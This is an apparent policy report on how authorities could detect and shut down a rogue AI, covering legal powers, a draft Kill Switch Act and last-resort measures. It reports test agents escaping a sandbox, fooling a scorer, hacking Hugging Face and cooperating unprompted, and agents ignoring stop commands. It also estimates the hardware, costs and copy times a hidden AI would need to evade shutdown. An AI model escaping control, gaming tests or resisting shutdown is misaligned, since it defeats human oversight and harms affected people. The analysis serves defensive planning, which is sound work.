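A broader US law from 2022 gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious attack and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It applies only once the federal cyber agency, CISA, puts a final rule into effect, and CISA postponed that rule to 2026. Pipelines got their own rule much sooner, three weeks after the Colonial attack, when the US government ordered their operators to report incidents within 12 hours. It later relaxed the deadline to 24 hours.

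An attacker who reaches a second machine in 29 minutes may finish the same day, so none of these deadlines would help the first victim. The reports are mainly useful for warning other potential victims and letting officials connect cases. Even for that, 72 hours is slow against malware like WannaCry, which spread around the world in seven hours. Companies in serious trouble usually don't wait for the deadline. Colonial called the FBI within hours, and OpenAI went public a day after discovering its role in the Hugging Face attack.

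A delay of a few days matters much less if the AI accumulates compute slowly. If its compute doubled every 21 days, it would grow by about 3% in 24 hours, 10% in 72 hours and 18% in five days. Shortening the legal deadline from three days to one would therefore achieve less than noticing the AI a week earlier.

A larger problem is that the rules may not require anyone to report a rogue AI, because they mostly cover break-ins, outages and harm. If the AI rented servers under a false name and paid its bills on time, the cloud company's systems would be working normally. Even if the company discovered the false name, it might close the account as ordinary fraud and report nothing.

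## Who could order action against an AI spread across many countries?

Suppose a cloud company reports a rogue AI, and investigators find it renting servers in Virginia, London, Frankfurt and Shenzhen. No single official could order all of those servers shut down. Each government has strong powers over machines on its own territory, but legislators wrote most of those powers to deal with criminals, hostile states or natural disasters.

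### What the US government could order today

| Power | Who uses it | What it could do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | A judge, at prosecutors' request | Let agents search or copy computers, sometimes remotely | Needs evidence of a crime; usually stops at the border |
| Seizure order | A judge, at prosecutors' request | Take servers, web addresses or money | Officials must first identify the property |
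| Emergency economic powers | The president, usually through the Treasury | Block property and ban dealings with a named party | Require a threat from abroad |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department | Forbid a company to share technology with foreigners | Do not order anyone to stop running a model |

A judge can approve a warrant within hours if prosecutors show good reason to expect evidence of a crime. They could do so if the AI had rented servers with a stolen card, but might not be able to if a willing helper had paid its bills. Courts have hardly begun to consider how criminal law applies when no person directs the software. Money may be easier to seize, because American law lets prosecutors bring a case against the property itself.

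Most US sanctions are based on emergency economic powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the Treasury could probably forbid American companies from hosting a foreign front company that an AI was using. These powers would be poorly suited to an AI that came from an American developer and worked through American helpers. They also include an exemption for "informational materials", which one litigant has already argued protects Anthropic's Fable 5.

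Export controls can take effect fastest. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that an "is informed" letter, the tool behind the June withdrawal, binds a company at once because the department can skip the public consultation that a new rule requires. The law applies most clearly to a model's weights, which are the technology itself. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, and the Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether their use of the model counts as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it. Even where the law applies, a letter would come too late to prevent the export if a rogue AI had already copied its weights to Frankfurt.

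An informal request might work faster than a legal order, because cloud companies can suspend customers under their own terms. It is unclear which agency should make the request, though. The FBI investigates crimes, CISA coordinates defenders, and the Commerce and Treasury departments have their own powers, but no law clearly puts any of them in charge of a rogue AI. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process even for judging the security risks of ordinary models. It proposes a new agency with its own emergency powers.

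### Britain, the EU and China

British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious harm to people. British intelligence agencies can also hack into computers abroad if a minister and a judge approve a warrant. In urgent cases, the judge can review the warrant afterwards. Britain could therefore act quickly against the London servers and might secretly interfere with those abroad.

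The EU splits this authority between the European Commission and member states. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Like the US order in June, such an order binds the developer but not others running copies of the model. German police, prosecutors and courts have power over the Frankfurt servers. EU rules also let prosecutors in one member state demand data directly from a company in another, within hours in an emergency, which would speed up attribution but wouldn't shut down a server.

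China's government has the most direct control over its own networks. Chinese law lets it restrict communications in a region during a public-security emergency, and the government cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots in 2009. It could presumably stop the Shenzhen servers within hours of deciding to. Other governments could ask it to but could not force it, and they might struggle to check whether it had done so.

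### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would settle who is in charge in the United States, at least for the largest developers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The details below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a draft dated ten days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same thresholds, reporting deadline and maximum penalties for the introduced version.

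| Clause | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI whose development used computing power worth over $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Required abilities | Stop the model running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts, shut the system down |
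| Incident report | Within 15 days of the company becoming aware |
| Emergency order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, may order action in proportion to the incident |
| Appeal | Within 48 hours to the Secretary, who has five days to answer; within 60 days to a federal appeals court |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions |

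#### What triggers an order

The Secretary may issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the AI down, or interference with one
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
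- the AI hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires damage. The Secretary could therefore act against an AI that was quietly gathering resources, before it had hurt anyone. But the incident must already have happened, so suspicion would not be enough. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is also very broad. Read literally, it could include a coding agent that cheats on a task, so officials would have to judge which cases deserve an order.

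#### Deadlines, appeals and fines

If the AI's compute doubled every 21 days, it would grow by 64% in the 15 days the draft allows for a report, on top of its growth before the company noticed. Unlike California's law, the draft sets no shorter deadline for emergencies.

The appeal clause is better suited to an emergency. A company may ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company would have to switch the model off before arguing its case, as Anthropic did in June. The appeals court could presumably still suspend an order, since the draft doesn't forbid it.

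The fines would hurt small companies more than large ones. At the maximum rate, a developer that earned $500 million a year would lose a full year's revenue in 25 days. One that earned $50 billion would take in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay $20 million a day for a while. The Secretary must also give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine, so the threat might not deter a company determined to keep its model online for another week.

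### Would the bill have covered the July breach?

The draft's lists of triggers for covered incidents and for loss-of-control scenarios both apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke out, so the company's lawyers could argue that the exclusion covers the whole episode. The government's lawyers could reply that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, because nobody had planned an attack on Hugging Face. The draft does not define "other structured testing", so either side might win.

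The revenue test is a second obstacle. OpenAI had not released the research model that did most of the damage, so the model had earned no revenue. New products would have the same problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model had no revenue in 2025, and a strict reading would leave it out until 2027. Officials would probably read the clause more broadly and count a company's models together. The draft also lets the Secretary revise the definitions every year.

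If the bill had applied, its loss-of-control clause would have described the breach well, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to fool the test's scorer. An order in July would have achieved little, since OpenAI began stopping the tests within hours of the alert on 19 July. An earlier report might have been more useful. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May, and staff noticed some of this around then, so a report within 15 days would have arrived around 10 June, a month before the break-in.

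All the breakouts at the four large developers in 2026 began in tests, so the exclusion could leave out most of the year's known cases. Some exclusion is reasonable, because developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and might test less if they had to report every simulated escape. Congress could still protect this testing by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

### Copies in other hands

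The bill applies to the company that runs the model. If a rogue AI copied its weights and rented servers in Frankfurt, the Secretary could order its developer to shut down the developer's own copies but could not order the German host to do anything. The Secretary's power to order an American host to act would also be doubtful. A cloud company that sells access to a developer's model might earn enough from the model to count as a covered company. But if it only rented machines to a customer, without knowing they were running the model, it would not be offering the model to anyone.

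In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) notes that any power to switch models off has the same limit, and therefore recommends evaluating models before developers publish their weights. Maldonado suggests sanctions or other international remedies for models outside US jurisdiction.

To stop a copy on somebody else's machine, officials would still need the host's cooperation, a warrant or a foreign government's help. Police rely on the same things to take down botnets across borders, which takes weeks at best. The bill would improve the developer's response, which is already the fastest part of the overall response, but would do little once the AI had left the developer's systems.

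### Will it pass?

As of late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be in a better position to promote it, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November and will control the House from January.

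The Senate has been less willing, and in September it blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a Republican, that would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). That month, the Democratic senator Mark Warner said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). President Trump had also promised to veto Democratic legislation if his party lost the midterm elections, though AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties cooperate. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order in September to explore a state-level kill switch, saying that Trump was doing nothing about it (AFP, *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

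Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects that AI systems do not yet both seize computers and resist shutdown, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring, Giella reports. The July agents did seize other people's computers, but OpenAI could still shut them down, so the case partly supports him. He also has a good argument for monitoring, because OpenAI took far longer to notice its agents than to begin stopping them. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is closer to this approach. It would have a federal standards agency develop ways to track AI agents, verify who built and operates them, and revoke their access. That could make it faster to identify who is responsible for an agent, a problem the Kill Switch Act barely addresses.

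### When does an incident become an emergency?

Even an official with clear authority has to decide when to use it. There are no clear thresholds for an emergency response, and Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks take different approaches to escalation. They also found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs, which makes early detection harder. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria for detection, and that developers practise their escalation procedures regularly.

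The Kill Switch Act's thresholds of ten deaths and $100 million are the kind the study found missing. But they measure harm, which an AI that gathers power slowly has good reason to avoid causing. A threshold for such an AI would have to be based on its behaviour, such as running outside its developer's control or renting servers under a false name.

Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which players advised the US president during a massive cyberattack, gives some idea of how senior officials would approach the decision. Each of its four runs lasted two hours and had ten to sixteen players, who were chosen for their careers and experience and needed no preparation. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The players received a briefing, questioned an expert, discussed options that their fictional staff had prepared and recommended a response. They then learned that AI agents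 were behind the attack and had to recommend another response.

The main obstacle to a decision was identifying the attacker, since the players' preferred response depended on who it was. They also lacked a way to analyse an unfamiliar model quickly. According to Smith and colleagues, many players noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need the developers' help to understand what it was fighting. It would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour.

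Finally, the players had no plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. Many said an effective response might be nearly impossible. The scenario made this conclusion more likely, because the AI had already spread around the world by the time the players learned of it. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about an AI on a few hundred rented servers, which officials might catch much earlier. In either case, officials without a plan would respond more slowly.

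### Last-resort measures

If an AI had spread too widely for anyone to find every copy, a government might consider attacking the infrastructure that all the copies need. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It assumes the AI is an imminent threat to humanity or to the survival of the US government.

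| Option | What it would take | Why it might fail | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Possibly 150 or more nuclear detonations in space | Buildings shield many computers | Failing power grids; possible nuclear retaliation |
| Internet shutdown | Control over organisations in many countries at once | Data can take many other routes | Disruption of banking, public safety and other services |
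| Counter-AI tools | Programs that nobody has yet built | The rogue AI might be stronger | The tools might themselves escape control |

#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that causes voltage surges in electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 explosions. Even a strong pulse might not destroy the computers, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens it about tenfold and large data centres may have similar protection.

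The power grid is more vulnerable than the computers, so the attack might hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers would also have trouble telling the attack apart from a first strike. Vermeer concludes that it may not be viable, and that cutting power to particular data centres would be better whenever officials know which ones the AI is using.

#### Shutting down the internet

The internet has no master switch. One option is to make the largest network companies stop announcing routes to their networks, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. Another is to disable the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer considers this the more practical target. Most lookups would probably still work for about a day because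 many networks keep copies of the records. An AI could also manage without web addresses more easily than people could.

Physically disconnecting the whole internet is not feasible, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting the busiest ones could slow an AI's spread, but existing copies would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate.

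#### AI against AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of counter-AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, partly because defenders could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for compute. But a hunter/killer AI under tight human control might be too weak to win, and one with more freedom could become another rogue AI. Gruetzemacher would mostly save such tools for the clean-up, because they cannot cut off an AI's compute or power immediately.

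None of the three would be much use against slow accumulation. A president might have the military means to use them, but would be unlikely to do so just because an unknown customer was renting too many servers. By the time the threat was obvious enough to justify the damage they would cause, the slow accumulation would be over.

### Decisions that could be made in advance

A government or company can save decision time by settling in advance what it will do when a particular alarm goes off. It can install circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Nuclear reactors, electricity grids and stock markets all have them. It can also plan the step-by-step escalation that Gruetzemacher recommends against a hostile AI, in which officials keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

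Circuit-breakers suit accidents, such as trading programs that trigger one another, because the problem ends once the systems stop interacting. But an AI that resists control can adapt to an automatic response. This scheme's weakness is that responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face. OpenAI's agents, for example, worked around every obstacle but were not trying to survive.

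The harm a mistake would cause may be a better guide, and Gruetzemacher also uses it when warning against automatic shutdowns of power and other critical infrastructure. Suppose an alarm is real with probability *p*, acting on a real alarm prevents a loss *B*, and acting on a false one causes a loss *C*. On average, acting prevents more loss than it causes if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, that is, if *p* exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*).

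Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing a test costs $10,000 and could prevent a $10 million breach. A pause is worthwhile if the alarm has even a 0.1% chance of being real. Shutting down a cloud region might cost $1 billion and prevent $10 billion in damage, so the chance would have to exceed 9%. If a monitor raises 100 false alarms for every real one, each alarm has about a 1% chance of being real, so the pause should be automatic but the regional shutdown should wait for more evidence.

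| Action | Who could decide | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one test | Software, by a rule set in advance | Some hours of lost work |
| Stop a suspicious account from adding machines | Software, as Amazon does for leaked keys | Inconvenience for one customer |
| Withdraw a public model | A named official or executive, using agreed criteria | Lost service for up to hundreds of millions of users |
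| Shut down a cloud region | Senior officials, following a rehearsed plan | Outages at hospitals, banks and other businesses |
| Cut off power or the wider internet | The highest political level | Possibly many deaths |

An automatic rule is useful only if it still works when the AI interferes with it. Gruetzemacher recommends that a circuit-breaker disconnect the system by default if somebody tampers with the breaker. For the most extreme cases, he suggests considering rules for what infrastructure operators should do if they can no longer reach the people in charge. Such rules would be dangerous if an ordinary communications failure could trigger them.

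### What a false alarm would cost

The June withdrawal of Fable 5 gives some idea of the harm that acting on disputed evidence can do. British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using the model when it went offline. Maldonado expects customers to pay for backup systems or hesitate to use the best American models for critical work. Some may switch to Chinese models with published weights, which no US authority could turn off. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, notes that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

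A false alarm could also make the next real threat harder to detect. Maldonado warns that companies may share less about their models' weaknesses if openness leads to a recall. Maldonado proposes giving a company written notice, time to fix the problem and a way to appeal, with a shutdown only if the fix fails. This seems fair for a jailbreak but far too slow for an AI that is copying itself, and Maldonado makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophe. The Kill Switch Act suits that exception better because it allows action first and an appeal within days.

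### Agreements between countries

No government can reach every server, so an early shutdown would probably depend on cooperation between countries. Many countries, including the United States and most of the EU but not China or Russia, belong to a cybercrime treaty with contact points available at any hour. These contact points can speed up requests for evidence, but each country's authorities still decide whether to stop a server.

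Gruetzemacher proposes that several countries agree in advance how to shut down systems simultaneously and disconnect infrastructure across borders. Vermeer concludes that planning with partners would allow quick local responses, so governments would not have to rely on drastic measures. A modest agreement could let a trusted foreign agency request a two- or three-day suspension while local officials examined the evidence. With such an agreement, Britain and Germany in the opening example might stop their servers on the day the Americans called.

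Such an agreement requires governments to trust one another's warnings, and the June order may have damaged that trust. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate kill switch against them, and that it may have reflected a real security concern. But the United States published no evidence that its allies could check. A foreign official asked by the United States to shut down hundreds of servers will want such evidence. If the two governments have never agreed on what to share, collecting and explaining the evidence could take longer than shutting down the servers.

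## Would an AI be easier or harder to cut off than a criminal network?

A rogue AI might be easier to cut off than a criminal network, mainly because a capable AI model needs far better hardware than the routers, cameras and television boxes that can run a botnet. Other differences, such as the AI's speed and the lack of anyone to arrest, could make it harder.

### How much hardware a copy needs

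The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Anyone can download its weights and try to run them, so it shows what it takes to run a strong model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July breakout, scored 88.8.

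The first two setups below come from vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide to running K3 with the program vLLM. Hyperstack, a cloud company, got K3 working on older chips, and Featherless, which sells access to models, describes a compressed version. The last two rows cover smaller, weaker models and come from a 2025 comparison that Willison (2025) quotes.

| Model | Chips |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 8 Nvidia GB300s |
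| Kimi K3 | 16 Nvidia H200s, in two servers |
| Kimi K3 | 32 Nvidia H100s, in four servers |
| Kimi K3, compressed | 8 Nvidia H200s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 Nvidia H100 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 consumer GPU |

Featherless considers the compressed version the smallest one that still behaves like K3. A computer with enough ordinary memory could run K3 without GPUs, but too slowly for an agent.

Hyperstack's 32 chips cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. The $150,000 that Sality's operator stole over eight years would have rented them for a little over three months. But one installation can handle dozens of requests at once. If it ran 32 agents in parallel, each would need to earn only $2 an hour to cover the rent.

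This barrier may not last, because a given level of ability tends to need less hardware over time. By August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single H100, was already beating o3-mini, a closed OpenAI model about six months older. The largest models keep growing, however. Spheron, another cloud company, notes that K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as its predecessor.

Models that anyone can download are also only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, which are harder for developers to train for.

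Nobody has published the most useful figure, which would be the hardware needed to run the weakest model that could survive on its own. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues) offers a suitable test, with 201 tasks in which AI agents try to acquire resources, copy out model weights, replicate on new machines and stay there. If only models of K3's size could pass, defenders could concentrate on data centres, but if a model running on a single consumer GPU could pass, a rogue AI would have almost as many places to run as a botnet.

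### Five companies own most of the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. A thorough search by these five companies could therefore cover most of the machines that could run a large AI model. Police hunting a botnet on millions of household devices have no similarly small group of owners who could search most of them.

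But resellers can hide who is using the chips, and the remaining 29% is also a lot of hardware. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the world total as of January 2026. The other owners' share of that total would equal over four million H100s, enough for more than 130,000 installations like Hyperstack's. Epoch AI does not have a full breakdown of these owners.

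Electricity use would help investigators find a large operation but probably not a small one. The Decoder's article puts the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, which works out to about 670 watts per H100. Thirty-two H100s would draw about 21 kilowatts, or roughly twice that with cooling and other equipment. A few dozen homes use as much, and so do many ordinary businesses.

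A register of chips could narrow the gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This threshold is based on processing speed, but the main obstacle to running K3 is memory, so the register would cover only some of the setups in the table. A threshold based on memory would be better for finding a rogue AI.

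Concentration is therefore more reliable at limiting how large a rogue AI could grow than at preventing a few copies from surviving. To test how reliable that limit is, researchers could rent servers under several names, run a harmless model on them and see how many of the servers the cloud companies found when they searched.

### Would governments try harder?

Governments would probably give a rogue AI far more attention than ordinary crime. The Colonial Pipeline and Sality cases suggest that the level of attention can determine whether a response takes weeks or decades.

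The extra effort would begin only once officials recognised the AI as a serious threat. In a March article in Fortune (2026), David Krueger, founder of the organisation Evitable, listed three incidents from the previous three weeks. One agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, and another deleted a Meta safety director's emails while ignoring her commands to stop. The third was the Chinese agent that mined cryptocurrency, which no law required anyone to disclose. Governments may see an AI that quietly rents servers as equally minor.

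Officials may also make a rogue AI a high priority too late. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The AI went rogue conspicuously, but the players took a few months to shut AI down internationally, and they still lost. The result depends on what the organisers assumed the AI could do, so it is little guide to how a weaker AI would fare. A better guide would be how officials treat the first rogue AI that leaves its developer's servers without causing noticeable damage.

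### Would any country shelter it?

Russia has left some ransomware gangs and criminal hosting providers alone, presumably because their victims were mostly abroad. Sheltering a rogue AI would be riskier, since the AI might turn on the country that sheltered it, so even rival governments would have a reason to help stop it.

That reason is weaker if a government believes it controls the AI or doubts that the AI is rogue. Officials might suspect a foreign rival of inventing the danger to shut down a successful local company. If the AI brought in money or hacked the government's enemies, officials would have a further motive to believe it was not a threat.

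A country might also shelter an AI by not looking for it. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, argues that if the United States and its allies tightly controlled chips, other countries might keep looser rules to attract business and talent. The first foreign request to cut off a profitable data centre customer will test whether such countries cooperate, especially if the evidence is incomplete.

### Defenders have AI too

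Defenders would have most of the world's compute and usually the best models. A rogue AI built from published weights would be some months behind those models. A stolen frontier model might match them, but there would probably be far fewer copies of it. AI already speeds up slow parts of a response, such as log analysis at Hugging Face.

Defensive AI has its own weaknesses. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic has patched only some of them. The best model may also refuse to help, as Hugging Face found.

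The defenders' AI might also be the same model as the rogue one. It could then have the same blind spots, or even cooperate with the copies it was supposed to find. Cooperation is a reasonable worry because OpenAI's agents began working together in July without anyone asking them to. Developers could test for this by asking a model to hunt for hidden copies of itself and comparing its results with an unrelated model's.

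### Machine speed

An AI can work through the night, try thousands of approaches and apply what it learns across all its copies. It could start rebuilding within seconds of a shutdown, whereas the booter operators who returned typically took a day or two.

Copying a large model can take hours. K3's weights fill 1,561 gigabytes, which would take about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Hyperstack's installation then took eleven minutes to start. A new copy could therefore be running in less than four hours if suitable chips were already available.

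A rogue AI's spread is mainly limited by the chips it needs. Palisade's theoretical case of 13,000 copies in twelve hours used much smaller models than K3. Running 13,000 installations of K3 would need 416,000 H100s, nearly 3% of the world's AI compute in January. No AI could take over that much hardware in twelve hours without the cloud companies noticing.

Speed would therefore help an AI most with small tasks, such as opening accounts and testing defences. Defenders can keep up where they have automated their response, as Amazon has for leaked keys, but not where they need a judge or foreign police to act. An experiment would be more informative than Palisade's if defenders repeatedly shut down an agent's servers in a closed network and timed how quickly the agent replaced them.

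### No one to arrest

Arrests can make a botnet takedown last longer. Police could arrest a rogue AI's human helpers but not the AI, which might recruit others.

But this difference also helps the defenders. A botnet's operator who loses every server still knows how to build a new network, whereas an AI can't plan anything while no machine is running it. Stopping every running copy would therefore be like arresting a whole gang at once.

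Stored copies are the weak point in this argument. K3's weights would fit on an ordinary hard drive, which needs no GPUs and almost no electricity. But a person or another program would have to restart the model, which would then need powerful chips. Investigators would have to search for backups as well as running copies, and could rarely be sure they had found them all.

If the weights were public, anyone could start the same model again. The new copy would not necessarily be rogue, because it would lack the old one's instructions, records, accounts and money. Removing those from a rogue copy could end its particular operation even though the model remained available.

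### An AI that earns an honest living

A rogue AI could write software or answer customers' emails for pay. Nobody would then have an obvious reason to complain, as with the North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases.

Models can probably do enough paid work for this to be realistic. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models can handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and that downloadable models reach the same level about four months later.

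It is harder for a rogue AI to earn more than its chips cost. Any company can rent out the same model or a better one, often on cheaper hardware, so competition pushes the price of AI labour down towards the cost of running it. A rogue AI that earned its money honestly might cover its costs but have little left to grow. It could grow faster by stealing, but its victims might report it. For an AI that gathers power slowly, this trade-off may be a more dependable obstacle than any identity check.

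Researchers could estimate how hard it would be for a rogue AI to pay for its own computing by studying agents that people run openly. If those agents can make a profit over a year after paying their full computing costs, a hidden one might do the same. If they keep running only because their owners subsidize them, a rogue AI's slow plan based on honest work would be much less plausible.

### People who want to keep it running

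Hardly anyone defends a botnet except the gang that runs it. An AI that did good work would have customers, and some of them might oppose its removal. Supporters of a useful technology can delay or prevent restrictions on it by legal means. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the June order, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 but declined to impose one.

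But these people were defending lawful products. Many would probably abandon an AI once they learned that nobody controlled it. The danger is greater before then, when a human front could present the AI as an ordinary business and its customers would believe it. Lawyers could then argue for weeks over whether the authorities had the right company.

### Harm to bystanders

Infected devices usually keep working for their owners after a botnet's control server is seized. An AI on rented machines may share a building, a network or even a server with hospitals and banks, so cutting it off could disrupt them too. That risk is greater because so many organisations depend on the same few cloud companies. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their compute from such companies.

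Officials would have little reason to hesitate if they knew exactly which accounts belonged to the AI, since the cloud company could close those and leave the rest alone. The choice would be hard if they knew only that the AI was somewhere in a large data centre, because cutting it off could also cut off other customers. Better attribution would therefore speed up the decision as well as improve coverage.

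Colonial Pipeline and the Japanese banks that went offline over PHP2Shell accepted heavy losses quickly, but they were protecting their own systems. A cloud company might be slower to cut off its customers to stop an AI that was attacking someone else or not attacking anyone.

### Could people shut down every copy?

AI safety researchers argued over this question on an online forum in 2024. Charbel-Raphael Segerie warned in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024) that AI might soon be able to copy itself and adapt without human help. He thought the world was approaching a point of no return and called for a nonproliferation treaty.

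In comments collected in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has since left OpenAI, argued that the danger from rogue AIs of roughly human ability was overrated. He thought they would have to live on the fringes of society and constantly resist attempts to stop them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less compute. The more work they did, the easier they would be to detect. He accepted that their crimes might be hard to prevent but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute.

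Segerie doubted that people would respond so firmly. Most AI is useful, so governments might hesitate to impose rules that burdened everyone. Identity checks at cloud companies might also miss AIs with human helpers. He expected the open-source community to keep making such agents cheaper to run because doing so would be profitable.

Donald Hobson, another participant, suggested that rogue AIs willing to steal compute, perhaps from most of the internet, might end up with more of it than the AI companies. The chip figures are evidence against this, because most devices on the internet could not run a model like K3, and the machines that could are mainly in data centres with professional security.

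Wijk made a narrower claim than Segerie's. He thought AIs of about human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. They could work as dozens or hundreds of separate groups, each with its own security, so finding one would not expose the others. He compared them with insurgencies and hacker networks, which governments have struggled to eliminate even with enormous resources.

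He did not expect such AIs to get hold of 5% of the world's GPUs. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and out of even more of it as newer chips came under stricter control. He also did not think that survival alone would let them take over or do great damage. They would probably need further abilities, many more resources or a role in something like the military to do that.

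Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took a position between the two. He doubted that anyone could easily stop people from buying or renting servers with eight powerful GPUs, and guessed that a large model might need 8 to 12 of them. K3 runs on four of them. Ngo had argued that a world able to pause AI companies could easily hold back rogue AIs too. Greenblatt thought this was only about 60% likely, and estimated that powerful AIs at large could make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20% less likely to work.

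Much of the disagreement disappears if survival and takeover are treated as separate questions. Wijk argues convincingly that a rogue AI could survive, because defenders would have to find every group while the AI would need only one to remain. Ngo argues convincingly against a takeover as long as the surviving groups are small and legitimate AI keeps improving. Since 2024, a few companies have come to own a larger share of the chips, which supports Ngo's case, but the US rule on identity checks for cloud customers is still only a proposal, which supports Wijk's.

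Greenblatt's worry about a pause is the hardest to dismiss. A small group of surviving AIs would fall further behind while the leading companies kept advancing, but it could catch up if they stopped. Governments planning a pause would therefore need to include a search for hidden copies. Ngo was more concerned about the millions of AIs that people would deploy deliberately, which would not need to hide or pay rent, and some of which would do very sensitive work.

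### Which comparison fits which situation

| Where the AI is | Closest comparison | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only on its developer's servers | Developer shutdown, as with Fable 5 | The AI might interfere with the shutdown |
| On a few rented accounts | Cloud suspension | It could open new accounts faster than a human customer |
| On many hijacked machines | Botnet takedown | It needs powerful GPUs, so fewer machines are of use to it |
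| In separate groups with their own money, machines and helpers | Insurgency | Each group has to keep paying for chips or stealing them |

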